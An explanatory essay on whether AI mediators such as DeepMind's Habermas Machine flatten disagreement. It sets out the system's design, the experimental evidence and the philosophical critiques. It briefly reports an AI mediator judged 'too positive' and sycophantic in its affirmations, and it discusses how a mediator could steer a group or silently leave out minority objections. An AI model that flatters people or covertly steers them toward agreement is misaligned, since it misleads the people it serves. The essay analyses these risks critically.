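# Does AI-mediated consensus finding flatten disagreement into bland agreement?

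## How an AI mediator turns individual opinions into a group statement

An AI mediator is a language-model system that reads the opinions of a group's members and drafts text meant to express what they share. The best-known one is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind tested on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and presented in *Science* in 2024. People type their views on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and within seconds the system returns a group statement, a short text for them to endorse, criticise or reject. Supporters see this as a quick and inexpensive way to find real common ground. Critics worry about flattening, a loss of real differences. The statement may contain less detail and dissent than the opinions it is based on, or the opinions themselves may become more alike.

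Deliberation is discussion in which people give one another reasons before they decide, whereas a poll or a plain vote only counts the preferences they already have. The most formal kind of deliberation is the citizens' assembly, in which a small but representative group of citizens, drawn by lot, meets to discuss a disputed question. France, Canada and Iceland have all used such assemblies for national policy. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) notes that assemblies are slow and expensive, work only up to a certain size, and give some participants more influence than others. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) starts from the underlying problem, which the political scientist James Fishkin describes as a trilemma between three democratic goals: that everyone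 takes part, that everyone counts equally and that everyone thinks the matter through. A mass vote meets the first two goals, and a small assembly meets the last two.

A mediator is a third party who helps people in a dispute find terms they can all accept. Often everyone meets in one room, but in caucus mediation each person communicates only with the mediator, in private, and the mediator then makes a proposal based on what each person said. People can be franker this way because they aren't performing for the others. The Habermas Machine is a caucus mediator whose users don't communicate with each other at any stage.

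An AI facilitator, by contrast, takes part in a live group discussion, where it summarises, asks questions or keeps order, for instance by making sure everyone gets a turn. Tessler, Evans and colleagues exclude this work from their account of AI mediation and assume that other software or a human moderator does it. The distinction matters for evidence about flattening because people in a facilitated discussion hear one another directly, whereas people using a mediator read only its version of the conversation.

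### The 2022 forerunner

DeepMind's first system of this kind came two years before the Habermas Machine. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to write statements that people with different views could approve. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, more specialised set of texts. To get questions on which reasonable people differ, the researchers had the model generate 3,500 from 152 hand-written examples, then removed by hand those that were nonsensical, full of jargon or likely to provoke extremist answers. That left 2,922 questions on British public affairs. The 3,211 participants, in 746 groups, wrote their opinions and then rated statements on two seven-point scales, one for agreement and one for the quality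 of the writing.

The language model reads the question and the group's opinions, then writes sixteen candidate statements. A second model, the reward model, reads the question, one person's opinion and one candidate, and outputs a number estimating how likely that person is to agree with the candidate. With five people and sixteen candidates, this produces eighty numbers. An aggregation rule, which is a method for combining many people's ratings or rankings, then uses these numbers to choose one statement.

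Bakker and colleagues used a social welfare function for this, a formula from welfare economics that combines the well-being of individuals into a score for the group. If u₁ to uₙ are the predicted agreement scores of the n members, the group's score is

W = [ (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α))

where α sets how much weight the worst-off members get. At α = 0 the formula is the plain average, which economists call utilitarian. As α grows without limit, it approaches the lowest score in the group. That is the Rawlsian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how the worst-off person fares. At α = 1, where the formula as written breaks down, the geometric mean takes its place.

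Suppose a group of five would give one candidate statement agreement scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, and would all give a second a 5. The utilitarian rule picks the first because its average is higher (6 against 5), while the Rawlsian rule picks the second because its lowest score is higher (5 against 2). Bakker and colleagues had people rate statements chosen under the different rules, and did not find that the Rawlsian rule served dissenters better. In the only comparison that rose above chance, the lowest rating was higher for the statement chosen for its average than for the one chosen for its lowest score. Their explanation is that choosing for the average already raises the lowest score. It is also possible that sixteen drafts from one model differ too little for the choice of rule to matter much, in which case the important decisions happen earlier, when the model writes the drafts.

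Users preferred the system's statements to those of the same model working from a prompt alone more than 70% of the time. They also preferred their favourite machine-written statement to the best opinion by another member of their group 65% of the time. On questions that split a group, 66% of the statements divided its members less than the bare proposition ("We should lower the speed limit"), and in 41% of these rounds everyone rated a statement "somewhat agree" or higher. These tests are fairly easy to pass, because the opinions were personal views rather than attempts at consensus, and almost any text with a qualification will divide people less than a one-line demand.

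In a harder test, the researchers checked whether the model had merely learned to write statements that please anybody. They left some members' opinions out of the prompt without telling them. Those members agreed with the resulting statement less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. So the statements depend on the particular people in the group, but the gap is modest, and much of the text could still suit any group.

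In an example that Bakker and colleagues picked at random, three people were asked whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One was content with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another wanted lower limits because of pollution, fuel and deaths. The third thought the limits were mainly fine and liked the reduced ones near schools. According to the model's statement, current limits were appropriate, but there should be stricter enforcement near places like schools and more education about the effects of driving too fast. The statement reads well, but it leaves out any lowering of limits, which two of the three people wanted. The second person's reasons appear only as topics for an education campaign that nobody had proposed. One case from a 2022 model proves little about such statements in general, but it shows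 that a statement can mention everybody's concerns and still leave out what some of them asked for.

### The Habermas Machine, step by step

The Habermas Machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. It keeps the two-model design of 2022 but chooses the winning statement differently and adds a round in which members can object.

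One question takes about fifteen minutes. Each member of a group, usually of five, has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. Opinions average 65 words and normally give a position and a reason for it. The generative model samples sixteen candidate group statements based on the question and all the opinions. The reward model then predicts how each member would rank the sixteen. The system uses these predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election, under a voting rule called the Schulze method, and outputs the winning statement.

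The system repeats this procedure to give the members several statements to choose from. It does so four times, according to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the article's supplementary materials. The members rate each statement for endorsement (how far they personally agree with it) and for quality, and they rank the statements. A second Schulze election, this time using the members' actual rankings, picks the initial group statement. Each member then writes a critique of it, again in private. The generative model receives the critiques, the opinions and the winning statement, and writes revised candidates. These go through the same predictions and simulated election before the members rank the remaining candidates. Finally, the members choose between the initial winner and the revised winner. They know throughout that an algorithm wrote the texts.

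Members therefore vote late in the process. The first round produces sixty-four drafts, sixteen for each of four statements. Members vote only on the four that won elections based on predicted votes, and no one reads the other sixty. Members can also influence the statement through critiques, and Tessler and colleagues found that people generally preferred the revised statement to the first one.

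Revisions vary in how much they change a statement. The explainer describes one session on whether voting should be compulsory, in which the researchers deliberately mixed output from the full system with output from versions that lacked some part of it. A statement from the full system won the first vote. It leaned against compulsion and suggested that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, an idea that none of the participants had brought up. After the critiques, the revised statements differed from it only in minor details, and one of the five members still dissented at the end. As with the education campaign in the speed-limit case, the model contributed a new proposal in the middle ground, as a good human mediator might. A group can therefore end up endorsing something that none of its members thought of.

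### What the two models learned from

The generative model is again the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned it on the opinions and critiques of 2,473 people, who had discussed 1,630 questions in 578 groups. It learned to imitate earlier machine-written statements that people had rated highly for quality. According to the explainer, the team did this in three rounds with new participants each time, and kept statements that averaged above 5 on the seven-point quality scale.

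The filter therefore screened statements for quality rather than agreement. Bakker and colleagues had made the same choice in 2022 because they wanted the model to keep producing candidates that take different stances, and the later selection step to find the one that suits the group. They had also told raters that a good statement is clear and coherent and justifies its position. In principle, this discourages empty wording. But they acknowledge that people may rate a statement's quality by how much they agree with it. If raters mark down well-argued statements that they dislike, the filter removes some of the sharper stances.

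The reward model is much smaller, a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, and it learned from the rankings that members gave to the statements they saw. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs (this person put statement X above statement Y) and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into scores. In such a model the probability that a person prefers X to Y depends only on the difference between their scores r:

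P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

The reward model scores each candidate statement based on the question, the person's own opinion and the statement itself. If two statements have equal scores, the model predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either one. If one leads by a point, its predicted chance of being chosen is about 73%. Training adjusts the model until its scores reproduce as many of the recorded choices as possible. A smaller part of the training also teaches it to predict whether people rated a statement's quality as high or low.

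Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that anyone could build a similar mediator by prompting ordinary chatbots to do both jobs. When the 2024 team tried a version of this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, it predicted people's rankings better than chance but worse than the small specialised model. That test was two years ago and the model is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how a current chatbot would do. The team's experiments removing one component at a time produced a more durable finding. The simulated election (predictions and vote-count together), which is what the system adds to fluent summarising, did most to produce statements that groups endorsed highly.

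### Why the designers count rankings instead of adding up ratings

Bakker and colleagues say that, for simplicity, their 2022 welfare functions assume one person's 6 means the same as another person's 6. Without this assumption, neither the average score nor the lowest score has a clear meaning, since both depend on comparing numbers across people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call the assumption questionable and drop it. They also raise the practical concern that adding up strengths of feeling rewards people who overstate theirs.

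When members rate statements, one member can change the winner by exaggerating. Suppose four members of a group rate statement P at 5 and statement Q at 4, and the fifth honestly rates them 3 and 5. P wins by 23 points to 21. If the fifth member instead claims a 1 for P and a 7 for Q, Q wins by 23 to 21. Rankings prevent this because the fifth member can only put Q above P, and P still wins by four votes to one. In the Habermas Machine, the member would have to exaggerate in the written opinion, which the reward model works from, but the same principle applies. Members can still misstate their order of preference, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues expect that some people would learn to do so after repeated use.

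A ranking, however, cannot distinguish a member who would slightly prefer another text from one who finds the text intolerable. Rankings also rule out the Rawlsian option, which requires knowing who is worst off. In the earlier example, one statement scored 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, and its rival scored 5 throughout. A count of rankings gives the first statement a 4–1 win, and the score of 2 counts only as one vote against it.

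### One election by hand

Five people rank three candidate statements, A, B and C. Two people prefer A, then B, then C. Two prefer C, then B, then A. The fifth prefers B, then A, then C. The Schulze method first counts, for each pair of statements, how many people prefer each one to the other.

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 3 | 2 | B |
| B against C | 3 | 2 | B |
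| A against C | 3 | 2 | A |

B beats each rival 3–2, although only one person ranks it first. A candidate that beats every other one head to head is called a Condorcet winner, and the Schulze method always elects one if it exists. Other rules can produce different results from the same five ballots. If each person had a single vote, A and C would tie with two each and B would come last. An instant runoff drops the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to each voter's next choice, so B is eliminated first and A then beats C 3–2.

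Sometimes no candidate beats all the others. Suppose nine people vote, four with the order A, B, C, three with B, C, A and two with C, A, B. A beats B 6–3, B beats C 7–2, and C beats A 5–4, so the majorities form a cycle. For these cases, *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) compares chains of victories. A chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its weakest victory, and one candidate ranks above another if the strongest chain from it to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. The strongest chain from A to C runs through B, with victories of 6 and 7 votes, so its strength is 6. The strongest chain from C to A is the direct win, with strength 5, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because A's direct win has strength 6 and the strongest chain back, through C, has strength 5. A therefore wins, and the rule in effect disregards the narrowest majority,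 C's 5–4 win over A. Schulze reports that more than 200 organisations now use the method, and lists the Habermas Machine and Habermolt, a system from 2026, among the decision tools built on it.

This voting rule suited the purpose because of how it handles near-copies. Sixteen drafts by one model in answer to one prompt are bound to include several that are almost the same, and the designers excluded only exact duplicates. Under many voting rules, near-copies distort the result. Suppose the same five voters are also offered A′, a light rewording of A. If each person has one vote and A's two supporters split between the two versions, the copy hurts A, and C wins with two votes to one for each of the others.

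Rules that award points can err in the other direction. If a first place earns two points, a second one and a third none, the original election ends with 6 for B, 5 for A and 4 for C. If A′ is then added directly below A on every ballot and the places earn three, two, one and zero points, A gets 10, B gets 9, C gets 6 and A′ gets 5. A has overtaken B although nobody's opinion of either has changed. In an AI mediator, a points rule like this would favor whatever the model writes most often. It would therefore allow steering, a shift in the group's decision that comes from the mediator and not from the members' views.

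Head-to-head counts avoid both faults in this example, since B still beats A, A′ and C by 3–2 each. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) describes the Schulze method as one of very few rules that resist clones in this way and are also monotone, which means that ranking a winner higher can never make it lose. However, candidates count as clones only if every voter ranks them next to each other. If the reward model's predictions place a third draft between two nearly identical drafts on any ballot, the guarantee of clone resistance does not cover them.

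### Where flattening could enter

A voting rule can only choose among the statements the model wrote. If one member holds a distinctive view and all sixteen drafts soften it, the election will pick the best of the softened versions. A clone-resistant rule doesn't help when all the drafts are alike. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine has no mechanism to make its candidates diverse or representative. *Deliberative Machines*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, builds fairness into the writing itself by letting every member's preferences influence the choice of each successive piece of text. Some other systems return several statements instead of one.

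The reward model has to predict a person's ranking of sixteen texts from a paragraph of about 65 words. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that it may do this less accurately for people who express themselves in non-standard English, who struggle to put their views into words or who differ from the people in the training data, which included too few over-65s. These errors may not be neutral, because when the model cannot identify what is distinctive about someone's views, its safest guess is what people generally like. A ranking predicted this way counts the person as one more typical member of the group. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest letting people see and correct the predictions made on their behalf, and having the system ask questions when it is unsure.

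Under the aggregation rule, B won the worked election as everyone's first or second choice. The ballots would look the same whether B was a detailed compromise that meets both camps halfway or a vague text that offends nobody. The rule also lets three people outvote two on every comparison, however strongly the two feel. It allows a statement that records where the group disagrees, but that statement has to beat its rivals on the same terms.

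Disagreement can also get lost because members don't talk to each other directly. In an ordinary meeting, everyone hears the discussion, so they can notice if the chair sums it up badly. In caucus mediation, each member knows only their own opinion and learns about the others' only through the group statement. If the mediator leaves out one member's objection, the others can't notice the omission because they never knew anyone had raised it. Only the member who made the objection can raise it again, in a critique that only the mediator sees.

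## The case for AI mediation: people endorse the statements and end up closer together

Tessler and colleagues assume that people need some agreement before they can act together, even if their views still differ. Contracts, jury verdicts and diplomatic agreements all require a group to accept a single text. Open discussion is an unreliable way to produce one, since some people exaggerate their positions to gain influence. Research on citizens' assemblies suggests that discussion can make opinions more alike or drive them further apart.

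Supporters of the Habermas Machine claim that it writes statements the members of a group want to endorse, and that the members' own positions are closer together afterwards. The first claim rests on the participants' own judgment. They know what they meant to say, so if they compare a statement with the alternatives and report that they agree with it, an outsider needs a good reason to call it a distortion. The evidence for the second claim comes from surveys of people's positions before and after the session.

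The researchers ran the experiments between January and August 2023. They registered their sample sizes, exclusion rules and main analyses in advance, which limits their ability to pick out flattering results later. Even Henrik Skaug Sætra, who criticises the project in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, calls the findings "statistically sound".

### The contest with human mediators

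The researchers also had people attempt the task to find out how hard it is. They recruited 439 participants for 75 six-person groups and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training in writing group statements and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay if the group preferred what they wrote. On each question, the other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the Habermas Machine.

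The machine had a real but small advantage over the human writers, who were amateurs with a few minutes to write. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. They also rated the machine's statements higher for endorsement and quality. The odds ratio for endorsement was 1.36, which means that if half of the human statements' ratings were "agree" or higher, about 58% of the machine statements' ratings would be.

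Length explains some of the gap. Machine statements averaged 126 words and human ones 105, although the researchers had used several pilot tests to get the human mediators to write more. Length affected the rankings and both kinds of rating. When the researchers controlled for length, people still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly.

A separate panel of 155 people then judged the statements. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether a statement summed up the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or was polarising.

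The article's one-page summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which outside judges rated the machine higher. The closest support in the results is the question about the writer's own opinion, which is narrower than fairness because a statement can be free of its author's opinion and still leave out someone else's. The outside judges rated the machine higher on writing and on capturing the majority view, but about level with an amateur on fairness and on capturing the minority's view, which matter most to whether mediation flattens disagreement.

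The comparison is also a fairly weak test of the machine. A professional mediator would normally question each party and go back to them with new proposals, but these mediators wrote one statement per question and never received a critique of it. The machine had no critique round in this experiment either, so the conditions were even, but neither side used the full procedure. In their later essay, Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that human mediators are competitive with AI in groups of up to five. They think the machine's main advantages are its speed and its potential to serve groups too large for any person to mediate.

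### What the critiques contribute

Three further experiments, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups, tested whether the members' critiques improve the first statement. When participants made a final choice between the initial winning statement and the revised one, they picked the revised one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. Some questions covered topics that the researchers had kept out of the machine's training.

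People might prefer a revised statement simply because it comes later, or because they worked on it and want that work to have been worthwhile, which psychologists call effort justification. To rule out effort justification, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. They ranked the statements informed by critiques higher, and this held after the researchers controlled for length. Since everyone had made the same effort, the content of the critiques must have made the difference.

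The members' preference for the revised statements is among the best evidence on the supporters' side, because the critique is the only point at which a member can object that something is missing. If the machine had only polished its prose in the second round, members should have had no reason to prefer the version written in response to their objections. The group's overall preference doesn't show whose objections the machine addressed, but an analysis of the wording suggests that the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than the first ones did.

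### How far the groups moved

Before and after the session, participants rated how far they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". From these ratings the researchers calculated group agreement, the gap in percentage points between the shares of the group on the two sides of the issue. People who choose the neutral midpoint count as part of the group but belong to neither side. In a group of five, the possible majorities and ties include these:

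| On one side | Neutral | On the other side | Group agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A group of five that splits three to two has 60% on one side and 40% on the other, so its group agreement is 20. If one person in the minority joins the majority, the split becomes 80% to 20% and group agreement rises by 40 points, to 60. Someone moving from neutral to the majority side raises it by 20 points.

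The measure does not reflect how strongly people feel, so it stays the same when a member goes from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree". It also does not reflect which side is ahead, so a group that goes from three–two in favour to three–two against stays at 20.

Group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main experiments, or about eight points on average. One person changing sides shifts a group's agreement by 40 points, so an eight-point rise would result from a net change of one person in every five groups, or one participant in 25. Agreement also rose in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people recruited to match the UK population, and endorsement there was about as high as among the paid online volunteers.

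The share of unanimous groups, meaning those whose members were all on the same side, however mildly, rose more noticeably, from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first experiment. The two results reflect the same movement. If every newly unanimous group had started at four to one, those groups alone would account for about six of the 8.6 points of measured convergence. Some will have started from other splits, so their contribution is uncertain. But quite possibly, much of the convergence consists of a last dissenter joining the rest, and whether that is welcome depends on why the dissenter moved.

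### What participants said about their own views

After each question, participants also reported whether their view had changed. In 60.3% of cases they said it hadn't, in 30.1% they said it had moved closer to the group's opinion, and in 4.6% they said it had moved in some other way.

Participants also chose the text that best expressed their current view, picking the final group statement in 66.6% of cases and their own original opinion in 33.3%. Together, the two answers imply that in at least a quarter of cases a participant reported no change of view and still preferred the group's statement to their own paragraph. A natural explanation for supporters is that the statement put these participants' existing view better than they had, perhaps with a consideration they had overlooked, so they hadn't given anything up. But these participants may also have preferred it because a polished text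 reads better than a paragraph written in five minutes, in which case their choice reflects style more than common ground.

In surveys reported by Tessler, Evans and colleagues, participants usually said they had influenced the outcome, and almost never said they had felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. They often said they had learned about the issue and other viewpoints, and that they liked the process. These answers are good evidence that the process is pleasant and doesn't feel coercive, but weaker evidence about whether it swayed participants, since people can be influenced without noticing.

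The more strongly someone endorsed the final statement, the more closely their later position followed the other members' starting positions. Tessler and colleagues take this to suggest that a good statement of common ground allows people to shift. The causation could also run the other way, because someone already warming to the group's view will probably like the group's statement more.

### Whether mediation causes the convergence

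Tessler and colleagues tested whether people move closer together simply because they learn from a group statement what the other members think. Another 372 people in 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Their group agreement fell by an estimated half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant.

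This control shows that the mediated groups did not converge merely because they learned what others thought. However, people in the control wrote no critiques, so they spent less effort on each question. They also never talked to each other, although Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, a summary for health communicators, reports that "unmediated discussions" failed to reduce disagreement. In a live conversation people can ask what someone meant, answer an objection or concede a point. In the experiment described in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people did talk, and discussion narrowed the range of opinions in every condition. The 2024 result therefore supports the claim that mediation reduces disagreement more than silently reading other people's opinions does, but not that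 it reduces disagreement more than conversation does.

It is also unclear how much of the effect is due to the AI. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. They suggest that the convergence may come from caucus mediation, whoever drafts the statements. The explainer *Habermas Machine* likewise reports that AI and human mediators raised group agreement by about the same amount. The contest with human mediators had no critique round, so these results also suggest that people can converge without writing critiques.

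This evidence is confounded because groups in the contest saw both statements, so even those that preferred the human's had also read the machine's. The most plausible reading is still that people move closer together when someone offers them a text written on behalf of all of them, and that a competent amateur can write one. If so, supporters should claim less for the machine's skill as a mediator and more for its availability, since most groups have no mediator. Critics also couldn't attribute the narrowing of opinion to something peculiar to language models if human mediators cause just as much of it.

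These results all come from small groups with little at stake. At most five people contributed opinions to each statement. The participants lived in the UK, most came through a crowdsourcing platform, and no policy depended on what they decided. They gave their final positions at the end of the session, so the figures don't show whether anyone still held the new view a week later. Tessler, Evans and colleagues ask whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

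### Reanalyses and related experiments

No outside team appears to have repeated the experiment with human participants. The data are public, though, and several researchers have reused them or tested parts of the method.

The most relevant reanalysis, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026), tests whether people endorse the machine's statements because the statements are vague. The researchers estimated the ambiguity of about 70 statements on each of eight topics. They had a language model play people with different viewpoints and judge whether each statement was compatible with various concrete cases. They counted a statement as more ambiguous the more these simulated readers disagreed. They then looked at how real participants had rated the statements, using only groups that had included both supporters and opponents of the position.

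The researchers had expected ambiguity to help by letting each side read its own meaning into the text, but they found that it didn't. More ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed. This supports the case for AI mediation, because aiming for high ratings should lead a mediator to write more specific statements.

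The reanalysis by Dong and colleagues is only suggestive evidence. It isn't independent, because Michiel Bakker co-wrote it and also co-led the 2024 study. The ambiguity scores come from simulated readers, and Dong and colleagues checked them against human judgments only on 20 university speech policies, where the correlation was a moderate 0.48. They also compared the machine's statements only with one another, so their method would not detect whether all of them were blander than the opinions that went into them.

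The thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses opinions from 1,034 of the participants to study how vulnerable and robust language models are in this kind of task. It covers only the opinion-writing phase, so it provides no evidence on whether people endorse the results.

A machine-scored test is less encouraging about the simulated election. The 2024 team had found that this step contributed most to high endorsement. If that holds generally, more candidates should help, since the election has more to choose from. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports running the Habermas Machine's method on Gemma 2, a small open model, with between one and 50 candidates. The statements were scored by egalitarian perplexity, which reflects how improbable a language model finds a statement from the standpoint of the worst-served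 member, so lower is better. The score was 15.54 with one candidate, when there is nothing to choose between, and 15.55 with 50, with no clear improvement at the sizes in between. No person rated these statements, and a text's probability under a model is a poor substitute for somebody's agreement with it. Still, the result fits the worry that many drafts by one model may offer little real choice.

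Experiments that gave AI other roles in bringing people together had weaker results. Google DeepMind's *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested AI facilitators in live text chats where groups of three decided how to divide a real charity budget. Across two studies with 879 people, the facilitators did not significantly improve group consensus. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), an AI spoke with people privately to prepare them for a negotiation. By their own short-term reports, it prepared them about as well as human mediators did. But 36.6% of its messages contained affirmation, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators' messages, and users often called it "too positive". After talking to the AI, people rated the issues in dispute as slightly more important. Those who talked to a human rated them as less important, which suggests that this group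 had become more flexible.

The favourable evidence therefore covers only one use of AI, drafting a text that a group can then criticise and choose. The Habermas Machine's results do not support using chatbots to chair meetings or coach the parties to a dispute.

### Common ground that includes disagreement

Tessler and colleagues anticipate the objection that agreement may not be a desirable goal. They answer that a group statement can describe a range of opinions rather than a single view, and that people may endorse it because they think it records the outcome of a fair process, even if it doesn't match their own position. They call this "settled disagreement".

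The answer depends on what Tessler, Evans and colleagues mean by common ground. They take the term from linguistics, where it refers to whatever the participants in a conversation accept for the purposes of that conversation, whether or not they privately believe it. A committee can work on the assumption that a budget forecast is right, even if some of its members doubt it. Common ground in this sense could take several forms, including a statement of shared values ("We believe ABC") and a statement that the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y, which could serve as the agenda for its next discussion.

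For a group arguing about the voting age, a statement of the second type might say that everyone wants young people to take more part in politics, that they disagree about whether votes at 16 would achieve this, and that they would all like to know what happened to turnout in places that tried it. Both sides could sign this without giving up anything. It would also save them from arguing about points on which they already agree, which the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson call economising on disagreement. They could then vote or negotiate on what remains.

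A third possibility is meta-consensus, in which people who still disagree on the answer accept the outcome as legitimate because they think the procedure was fair. Tessler, Evans and colleagues treat the machine's statements only as proposals, and write that the AI should support discussion and not "collapse opinions into a forced perspective".

The 2024 experiments didn't measure whether an AI mediator works this way, though one that did would have a good defence against the charge of flattening. Their endorsement question, "do you personally agree with this statement?", doesn't separate people who share the view in the text from people who merely accept it as a fair record. Tessler, Evans and colleagues also describe the statements in that study as the "We believe" type. The reward model was trained on rankings by agreement, so training did not particularly reward mapping a dispute when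 the machine could write something that more members would agree with.

Group agreement cannot detect settled disagreement either. Suppose a group splits three to two on the voting age and ends the session with the same split, but with a shared and accurate understanding of what divides it. Its score stays at 20, as it would for a group that learned nothing. If one of the two people in the minority gives in without understanding the others' reasons any better, the score rises to 60. To find out whether a mediator produces the better kind of common ground, researchers would have to ask members on each side whether the statement describes their disagreement correctly, and ask those who lost whether they accept how the group reached its decision.

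## The case against: agreement is the wrong thing to optimise

The researchers behind the Habermas Machine judge it mainly by how strongly people endorse its statements and how far their positions converge. Its critics, most of them philosophers and political theorists, object less to the results than to the yardstick. Their case comes down to a short argument:

1. Deliberation is valuable because it tests people's reasons and brings their conflicts into the open.
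2. A system rewarded for endorsement optimises something else, namely wording that people will approve.
3. People can approve a text although nobody has tested their reasons or exposed their conflicts.
4. So a group can strongly endorse its statement even though its deliberation has failed.

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise has wide support. Habermas (2022) writes in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* that "to argue is to contradict", because people who never criticise one another can't learn from one another. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) finds a similar commitment in Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and the later Rawls, who all wanted deliberation to make real conflicts of value visible. Other theorists put more weight on agreement. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*,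 cite Joshua Cohen's view that an outcome is legitimate only if free and equal people could agree to it for good reasons. But Cohen's standard also requires reasons, so a text that people like for its polish would not meet it. The premise is safe if it means that testing reasons is one of the things that make deliberation valuable, but not the only one, since people also deliberate to decide what to do.

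The second premise is largely true, since Tessler and colleagues, who designed the system, describe its goal as "maximizing group approval ratings". But people may approve a statement because they find a good argument in it, and the training favoured drafts that people had rated highly for quality.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, thinks this defence misses the point because the machine takes people's preferences as given and looks for a text that satisfies them, whereas deliberation should give people room to ask what they ought to prefer. Palomo Hernández also calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian, which fits the 2022 system, which uses average scores, better than the 2024 one, which uses rankings. But the complaint about preferences applies to both systems. The best answer to it is that members read and criticise a statement based on other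 people's opinions before they choose, so they have at least one chance to reconsider.

On the third premise, *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) cites research on human groups in which well-run, respectful discussions failed to improve anyone's understanding. That evidence concerns good manners rather than endorsement, but it shows that a discussion can look healthy and achieve little. It is also easy to imagine five people endorsing "young people deserve a voice" for five incompatible reasons and never discovering that their reasons conflict.

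The argument is therefore sound, but it shows only that high endorsement *can* coexist with failed deliberation. Schools still set exams even though students can get high marks without learning much. To show that agreement is the wrong thing to optimise, the critics also have to show that selecting for approval makes approval a worse guide to the quality of deliberation. This is plausible, because a draft that spells out a conflict gives somebody a reason to mark it down, so a system that picks the best-liked draft will tend to discard it.

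The failure would be hard to notice because it looks like success. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) describes simulated policy debates between AI agents in which "artificial consensus" hides the collapse of the discussion. Using a different language model for each value perspective considerably reduced this artificial consensus. The agents stood in for participants, so the result applies to mediators only by analogy, but the Habermas Machine does draw all its drafts from one model.

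### Sætra: better wording is not deliberation

Sætra argues in Communications of the ACM that by concentrating on agreement the Habermas Machine "reduces deliberation to optimizing language". The worry is that it finds wording everyone accepts but leaves the underlying tensions untouched. Sætra says deliberative theory has itself moved from rational consensus towards models that give more room to pluralism and conflict. *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, a post on the political science blog The Loop, similarly argues that deliberation is about what happens when citizens meet, not just about finding the best outcome. Sætra agrees, and thinks much of deliberation's value comes from the friction of direct contact.

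Sætra also suspects that endorsement means less when a machine wrote the text. People tend to judge humans and machines by different standards. If they see the machine as neutral, they may accept wording from it that they would question from a neighbour.

Supporters reply that people often need a shared text before they can act together. A housing association that has to send the council one letter by Friday can't wait for its members to resolve their differences.

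Sætra nearly concedes this by saying that technology can't optimise deliberation but might be able to optimise consensus finding. Much of the objection would not apply if a group used the machine as a drafting aid after debating the matter. It would still apply to the designers' intended use, since they present the procedure as deliberation and suggest it for citizens' assemblies.

### Habermas against the Habermas Machine

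The Habermas Machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, who is credited with the idea that ideal deliberation ends in agreement. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions the kind of agreement a consensus generator would produce. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reads Volpe as arguing that Habermas treats consensus as a precondition of discourse, not as the goal that should shape it.

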